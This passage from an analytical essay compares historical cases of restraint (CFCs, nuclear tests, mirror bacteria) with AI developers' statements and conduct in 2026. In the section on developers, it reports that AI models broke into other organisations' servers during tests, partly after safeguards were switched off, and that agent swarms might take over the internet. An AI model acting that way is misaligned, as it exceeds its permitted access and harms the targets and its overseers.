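The Montreal Protocol banned its members from trading CFCs, and later products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that this turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Suppose trade in refrigerators and similar goods is worth 10 to a country that can trade with everyone, and replacing CFCs costs it 2. Without trade restrictions, each country saves 2 by staying out of the treaty, because it benefits from the protected ozone layer anyway.

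If members trade only with members, who make up a share s of the world market, joining is worth 10s − 2 and staying out is worth 10(1 − s).

| Share of the market inside the treaty | Value of joining | Value of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 8 |
| 60% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 7 | 1 |

Once members of the CFC treaty make up more than 60 percent of the market, every other country does best to join, but below that share a member would rather leave. To prevent this, the negotiators made the treaty take effect only after at least eleven ratifications, from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. Cheaper substitutes would lower the threshold, to 55 percent if replacing CFCs cost 1 instead of 2.

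Besides the trade restrictions, the treaty induced poor countries to join by giving them ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay. China and India joined only after the fund existed. By 2009 every member state of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

Governments could also check on one another, because CFCs mix into air that anyone can sample. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and other researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

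By the same arithmetic, such a treaty would have failed if giving up CFCs had cost each country 12 instead of 2. A country would have done better to stay out even if everyone else had joined, because losing all its trade would have cost it only 10.

### Limits between nuclear rivals

The governments that built up huge nuclear arsenals also agreed to some limits on them. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, without a treaty. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States followed two weeks later. Each government held back while the others did, as the competition explanation predicts.

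In 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. By then radioactive fallout had turned up in milk and in children's teeth. Each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance. The treaty left out underground tests because they were harder to tell from earthquakes and the two sides could not agree on inspections. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, and France and China, which did not sign, went on testing in the atmosphere. The treaty greatly reduced fallout with little military disadvantage to the countries that signed, but it did not stop the arms race.

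The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen from more than 60,000 in 1986 to about 12,000. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles and to let each side post inspectors at the other's factories. Most of the cuts came after the Cold War ended, when the two governments had less to fear from each other, and both kept enough weapons to retaliate. The cuts are therefore better evidence that rivals will give up weapons they no longer need than that rivals will give up an advantage.

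### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these parts reversed. Nobody has made one, but Glickstein and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by RAND, that one could be developed in ten to thirty years.

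Some biologists wanted to build mirror cells. Kate Adamala told The New York Times (2024) that the idea was "inherently incredibly cool" because a mirror cell would start a second tree of life. Biologists also saw a medical use for the cells, which could manufacture mirror proteins. The body breaks these proteins down slowly, so they might make long-lasting drugs. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a group that hoped to build mirror cells.

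In December 2024 Adamala and 37 other scientists called for work on creating mirror bacteria to stop. *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, their paper in *Science*, explained how such a bacterium could become an unusually dangerous germ. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might respond weakly to mirror ones. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and it could feed on simple nutrients that have no left or right form. In the worst case it would spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

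Most of the group had been sceptical at first, and some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. This is evidence that people with a stake in a project don't always explain away its dangers. But their stake was modest, because chemists can already make mirror molecules without mirror cells. The J. Craig Venter Institute, where several members work, writes in *Risks of mirror bacteria* that it can think of no beneficial application that would offset the risks.

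Other experts doubt the danger. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington argues that mirror bacteria would compete badly with ordinary bacteria and probably would not survive well. Computer simulations suggest that few antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but Ireland reports that the evidence about immune systems is less certain. One view at a US National Academies workshop was that it was too early to identify ways of reducing the risk.

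Institutions have nevertheless acted, mostly by withholding money. Renaissance Philanthropy, an American organisation that supports science, announced in November 2025 that it would not fund work towards mirror organisms. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board advised in March 2026 that international safeguards should be in place well before mirror life becomes possible. In July the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal funding for a category of dangerous research that includes creating mirror organisms. According to a footnote, stopping every American organisation would require a new law, so a laboratory with only private money could still go ahead. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has convened a working group to recommend where governments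 should set limits.

Refusing to fund the research works only if nearly every funder refuses. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) warn that researchers could otherwise find another funder. Their paper, *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, estimates that $500 million to $1 billion might bring mirror bacteria closer. Few could afford the attempt for now, but Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, explains that two legitimate kinds of research could together lower the cost. Some biologists are making larger mirror molecules, while others are learning to assemble ordinary cells from scratch. Scientists disagree about whether anyone should make a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, because it would be useful for drugs but also a large step towards a mirror cell.

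Preventing the creation of mirror bacteria will become harder over time if more laboratories gain the ability to build them. Suppose each capable laboratory has a 1 percent chance a year of trying. The chance that at least one tries within ten years is 18 percent with two laboratories and 87 percent with twenty. This is the unilateralist's curse again, which is why Adamala and colleagues also want controls on mirror genomes and other components.

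No researchers are known to be working towards mirror life now. Nobody could build it yet, so its absence does not show that restraint has worked. The scientists' change of course is stronger evidence of restraint, because they gave up a goal after reading a forecast, without any accident having happened.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Cost of stopping | Who could go ahead | Visible harm | Means of checking |
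|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A delay of months | A few laboratories | None | Colleagues and funders |
| CFCs | Moderate, then lower with substitutes | Many countries, few large producers | Ozone loss, measured from 1985 | Air samples and trade records |
| Atmospheric tests | Low, since underground tests continued | Four nuclear powers, three of which signed | Fallout | Detection from abroad |
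| Warhead cuts | Low, since enough weapons remained | Mainly two countries | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Satellites and inspectors |
| Mirror life | Low | Nobody yet | None | Funders, so far |

In every case, stopping required little sacrifice, either from the start or later on. The race to build the hydrogen bomb, by contrast, continued even though other conditions favored restraint: only two countries were involved, everyone had seen what the atomic bomb did to Hiroshima, and large tests were hard to hide. Both countries went ahead because the leaders of each thought that holding back could leave them at the other's mercy. Few competitors and a visible danger are therefore not enough to produce restraint when people expect to lose a great deal by stopping.

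Visible harm is not necessary either, since biologists held back twice without any. It may matter more when an industry has to change. CFC producers could call the hypothesis of ozone depletion speculative, but this became much harder once the ozone hole had been measured.

Checking compliance matters most when cheating would bring an advantage. The biologists of 1974 had no inspectors, but someone who broke the moratorium would have gained only a few months' lead and could hardly have published the results. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) discusses Asilomar alongside the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states that took effect a month later. The treaty had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme despite having joined.

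The cases also give some support to the accepted-gamble explanation, which predicts that people will stop when the benefit shrinks. Substitutes reduced what society stood to lose by giving up CFCs, and chemical synthesis did the same for mirror bacteria. But five cases chosen because somebody held back cannot show how often these conditions lead to restraint. The cost of stopping is also easier to judge in hindsight. In the 1970s CFC producers warned of severe economic damage, and they put serious effort into substitutes only when they expected regulation. Stopping therefore became cheap partly because governments had moved towards regulating CFCs.

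### Whether AI promises too much to give up

None of these technologies promised its owner gains as large as those people expect from AI. If a country believes that AI will multiply its wealth or give it lasting military superiority, losing some trade will not keep it in a treaty, just as it would not have in the example where giving up CFCs cost 12. Cuéllar and colleagues similarly explain that mirror life should be easier to prevent than nuclear weapons because nuclear weapons gave their owners a strategic advantage.

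One reply is that an expected gain depends partly on beliefs, which can change. Cuéllar and colleagues recall that early in the nuclear age some people hoped to use nuclear explosions for large-scale excavation, an idea that governments later dropped. Mirror cells looked medically valuable until biologists compared them with other ways of making the same molecules. A government that came to think it could not control advanced AI would also expect less from owning it, however powerful it was. The reply is weaker for AI that companies already sell, because their customers know from experience that it is useful.

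People's expectations of gain can also rise quickly. In 1976 Boyer helped found Genentech to make medicines with recombinant DNA. When the company first sold shares to the public in October 1980, the price more than doubled within an hour. Anyone proposing a moratorium then would have had to persuade shareholders as well as biologists.

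## What AI developers who warn of extinction have done

Advanced AI differs from the historical cases because the people who build it are among those who warn about it most loudly. The heads of several leading companies have said it could end humanity, and their companies have kept making it more powerful. They also explain their reasons for continuing in public, so anyone can compare those reasons with what the companies do next.

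### From one sentence to a call to slow down

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it. The statement did not call for developers to stop, though an open letter two months earlier had called for a pause. Elon Musk signed that letter and announced his own AI company in July.

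By the summer of 2026, AI systems were doing much of the work of building their successors. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control it. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools a slowdown would need, but they did not ask for a slowdown.

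John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at another company, signed the letter partly to establish "common knowledge" that developers may need a way to coordinate. If employees had kept quiet because of pluralistic ignorance, each wrongly thinking their colleagues were unworried, the letter should have corrected the mistake. The companies kept building after July, so that mistake was probably not the main obstacle.

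That same month OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had broken into three organisations. Some observers pointed out that people had switched off some of the safeguards, according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), replied the next day that Coxon was right. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger, giving his own estimate and not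 the company's, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Four days after the resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI and the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that companies must improve their models more slowly. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the internet. Musk, Altman and Hassabis backed him within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026).

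On November 30 Amodei published a second essay, which proposed legislation. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's, and Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the companies as begging someone to stop them.

Amodei wrote in September that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Altman said it does not mean stopping, but that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Such a pledge is hard to check, because outsiders cannot see how fast a company could otherwise have gone. If AI doubled the speed of research and a company used only half of the increase, it would keep the pledge while moving 50 percent faster than before.

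### What the companies built, released and spent

In June, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5, and filed a draft application to sell shares to the public, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.6 Sol when it disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The companies kept improving their models after the September statements. On December 2 VandeHei and Allen described the models as "growing more powerful by the day".

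AI developers also kept raising money. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion. That broke the record of $75 billion set in June by SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

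Some developers have also chosen to wait, citing safety. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment work. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable.

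Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead of a rival, the delay halved its lead. The delay is better evidence of concern than an essay, since a company that cared only about winning would not give up six weeks for nothing. But a stolen model would be a disaster for Anthropic's business, so a company that cared only about profit might also have delayed training to prevent theft.

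The 14-day wait is easier to interpret because Amodei also suggested that Congress require every company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Acting alone, Anthropic accepted a wait about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. A company held back by competition would behave this way, but so would one that wanted credit for a small sacrifice and did not expect Congress to require the larger one.

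Holding back a finished model may also do less than it seems to if the danger is that a model escapes control, because that danger begins before release. The July break-ins happened during testing, and one of the models involved at each company was still unreleased. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* and reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest unreleased models are too dangerous to release. VandeHei and Allen add that some staff want to stop training new ones.

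### The reasons for continuing

Developers give four main reasons for continuing to build AI. The table lists each reason, the explanation it supports, and conduct that would make the reason hard to believe.

| Reason | Explanation it supports | Conduct that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A careful builder is better than a careless one | Competition | The company drops precautions whenever it falls behind |
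| Rivals will not stop | Competition | The company carries on after its rivals have verifiably stopped |
| The benefits are large | Accepted gamble | The company rejects a safer way of getting the same benefits |
| The risk can be managed | Disbelief in a large risk, or denial if the confidence is wishful | The company keeps its schedule when its safety research fails |

**The careful builder.** *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the fullest statement of this argument. Amodei writes that Anthropic's founders hoped to make every company's AI less risky than it would have been without Anthropic. They would publish safety methods that others could copy, and attract talented people whom competitors also wanted. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then become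 more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He calls this a "race to the top".

This goes further than the replacement argument, because Amodei claims that building makes things better. Whether it does depends on how the other companies respond. Suppose that without the careful company, someone else would build the decisive system with a 20 percent risk of disaster. The careful company would build it with a 10 percent risk and has an even chance of getting there first. If its rivals do not change, the overall risk falls to 15 percent. If the extra competition makes them hurry and their risk rises to 30 percent, the overall risk stays at 20 percent. If their risk rises above 30 percent, the careful company has made things worse.

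Amodei admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is leading its competitors in a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and that its idea of the top is still far from safe enough. He also points out that Amodei concedes the strategy works to some extent from second place. If so, a company could set an example without trying to be first.

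This dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic. Amodei's stories about recruits are evidence that rivals copy some practices, but he is also defending his own strategy. Coxon, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, concluded that neither was acting responsibly. According to Stanciuc, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake.

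The employees' letter says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One signer, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Coxon described researchers who see the hazards clearly but continue because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. These statements fit the coordination game, in which each party would hold back if it were sure the others would too.

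In January Amodei and Hassabis both said they would favour a pause if their competitors paused too, but in November Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three grounds: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. Only the first would disappear if every rival stopped, so by his own account Anthropic has reasons to keep building besides competition. Perhaps he would welcome a short joint pause at a dangerous moment and oppose a long one.

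Although OpenAI treats competition partly as a trap, Altman and Brockman write in its *People must remain in control of the future* that commercial competition also drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. If they are right, a company has some reason to compete even when it could safely stop.

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Altman and Brockman also mention treatments for diseases, scientific discovery, new businesses and national security, and call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

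Longer life is also the benefit that makes the largest risks acceptable in Jones's models. At a risk aversion of 2, Jones's planner accepts a risk of about 5 percent for faster growth alone, and 29 percent if AI also halves the death rate. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent is above the first figure but could be below the second. A person who shared Hubinger's estimate and Amodei's hopes for medicine could therefore go ahead even with no rival, and without deceiving himself.

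But that comparison is between building AI and never building it. A slowdown would only postpone the cures, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the danger. The large benefits are a reason to build AI eventually, but a weak reason to build it at the current speed. Some of those benefits also go to the people making the decision. In a January essay, Amodei wrote of a "trap", which Quartz explains as the trillions of dollars at stake.

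**The risk can be managed.** Amodei argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, so he objects to comparing AI development to rolling dice with fixed odds. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and promises that if Anthropic concluded AI could not be built safely, "we would stop".

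This reason is the hardest to combine with the others, because someone who expects the risk to become very small is hardly risking extinction, which leaves less to explain. But Hubinger, who runs the research that is supposed to make the risk small, wrote that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to a plan for superintelligence. Amodei and Hubinger can both be right, since a problem may be solvable even if nobody has solved it yet. But Amodei's confidence then depends on work that his company has yet to do, and the promise to stop is most meaningful if Anthropic decides beforehand which failures would make it stop.

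Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it, and that he has to hold it because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. But Amodei has also made admissions that would be surprising from someone in ordinary denial. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January he named AI companies themselves as a source of risk and remarked that this was awkward for the head of one. Still, a person can admit his part in a danger without acting on it, so the admission matters less than what Anthropic gives up.

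### Advertising, regulatory capture and disbelief

All these reasons come from people who want the public to think well of them. Readers can learn from essays and posts which reasons developers are willing to state, and from delays what they are willing to lose, but not what Amodei or Altman would privately say about the odds of extinction. Some observers think the warnings serve another purpose.

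Some people suspect that the warnings are advertising. The media scholar Michael Serazio argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) that investors in the most valuable companies in history want to believe they are buying the most powerful technology in history. A warning that AI could kill everyone suggests that it can also do ordinary office work. Serazio thinks the warnings can help sell shares even if the risks are real, whether or not anyone intends them to, and he does not accuse the developers of lying.

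The record share sale, ten weeks after Amodei's first essay, shows at least that the warnings did not frighten investors away. But advertising does not explain some of the other conduct well. Coxon quit his job and left the industry. He denied that the fears were a "marketing stunt", according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). OpenAI put off its own share sale when interest in AI was at its height. The warnings have also lost the companies goodwill in Washington, where lawmakers have come to see AI leaders as a political liability, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026). If the warnings were only advertising, the companies would have had reason to stop once they began to lead to bills against AI.

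David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, suspects the companies of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to burden competitors. He argues that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb but makers of small, specialised models cannot. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while one with revenue of $100 million would spend half.

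The strength of this objection depends on whom a law would cover. Amodei's proposals concern companies at the frontier, so they might not cover a small business that adapts an existing model, but they would cover a newcomer trying to reach the frontier. Some of his other positions count against the objection. Mowshowitz quotes him as wanting states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and opposing any weakening of companies' liability for harm. A large company seeking favorable rules would usually prefer a single national law that protected it from lawsuits.

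In September Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Anthropic has since partly met the challenge with its six-week delay and by giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. But the test is unfair to a company in a coordination game, which could sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first.

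The companies may also have wanted to avoid stricter government limits. When Amodei published his first essay, Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI, and the midterm elections were 51 days away. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Amodei would have written the same essay whether he feared extinction or Sanders's bill.

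Many other people involved in AI, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the investor Marc Andreessen, do not think the danger is real, so their conduct needs no special explanation. Coxon wrote that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone, but the 1,171 signers of the employees' letter are a small fraction of the staff of Google and Meta. Those who did not sign may have disbelieved the warning, disliked the remedy or worried about their jobs. The conduct of officials who think the main danger is losing to China needs no special explanation either.

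Disbelief cannot explain why Hubinger stays, since he believes in the danger, or why the three company heads who signed the 2023 statement continue. But some of a company's staff may think the risk is negligible, others may accept it for the benefits, and others may stay because they expect a rival to be worse. They can agree to continue for different reasons, much as the voters in the discursive dilemma agreed for opposite reasons.

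### Obstacles to slowing down together

If competition keeps the companies developing AI, an agreement among them should help. Under Amodei's three-step plan, each company first admits outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries then agree on common standards and limits to the speed of progress. Finally, governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. A company can take only the first step alone, and Anthropic has begun it.

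American law makes it harder for AI companies to coordinate on safety. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they offer, because such agreements usually hurt customers. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need the government's support. ABC7 reports that Altman thought companies should start coordinating on safety without waiting for legislation. But as long as the law is unclear, each company's lawyers have a reason to advise against the assurances that would let rivals trust one another.

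The government can remove this obstacle by imposing a slowdown itself, but so far it has preferred promises from the companies. On September 29 they signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Amodei writes that the accord recommends that the whole industry take steps similar to Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators.

Such evaluators could supply the reliable information about each rival's activities that a slowdown needs. But watching a company does not limit its speed. VandeHei and Allen noted on December 2 that there were still no new laws or real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. OpenAI's proposed limits are also vague. Altman and Brockman want "evolving limits" on AI's abilities and proof of adequate safeguards before each new threshold. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on their memo, Downes (2026) calls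 this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

The November midterm elections made legislation more likely. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027, and Lotz reports growing calls for restrictions on AI development. The result does not show that people were voting against extinction, because very few voters in The Argument's poll earlier in the year had named AI as a top issue. New laws might deal with other harms without slowing development of the most advanced models, and President Trump can veto them.

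China is the hardest obstacle, and Amodei treats it as a limit on everything else. If American companies slow down by more than their lead over Chinese ones, he writes, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". Suppose the lead is six months, and the Americans halve their speed while the Chinese keep theirs. After a year, the Americans have made six months' progress and the lead is gone. The slowdown has delayed dangerous AI by six months. A different speed would change how long the slowdown lasts, but the delay could never exceed the lead. If the lead is less than a year, the democracies cannot get the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for unless they lengthen it or China slows down too.

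He supports restrictions on exports to China, and Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and owe much of their present advantage to computing power. He also wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China. The two aims may conflict, since a government is less likely to trust a rival that is trying to keep it behind. Beijing rejected his September call to hold back Chinese AI, and Berkowitz observed at the time that nobody in China seemed to be having a similar change of heart.

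The two governments have taken one small step. When China's leader made a state visit in September, the White House agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Through the hotline, each side can learn that the other has had an accident, but not that the other has slowed down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a joint stop depends on news of a slowdown.
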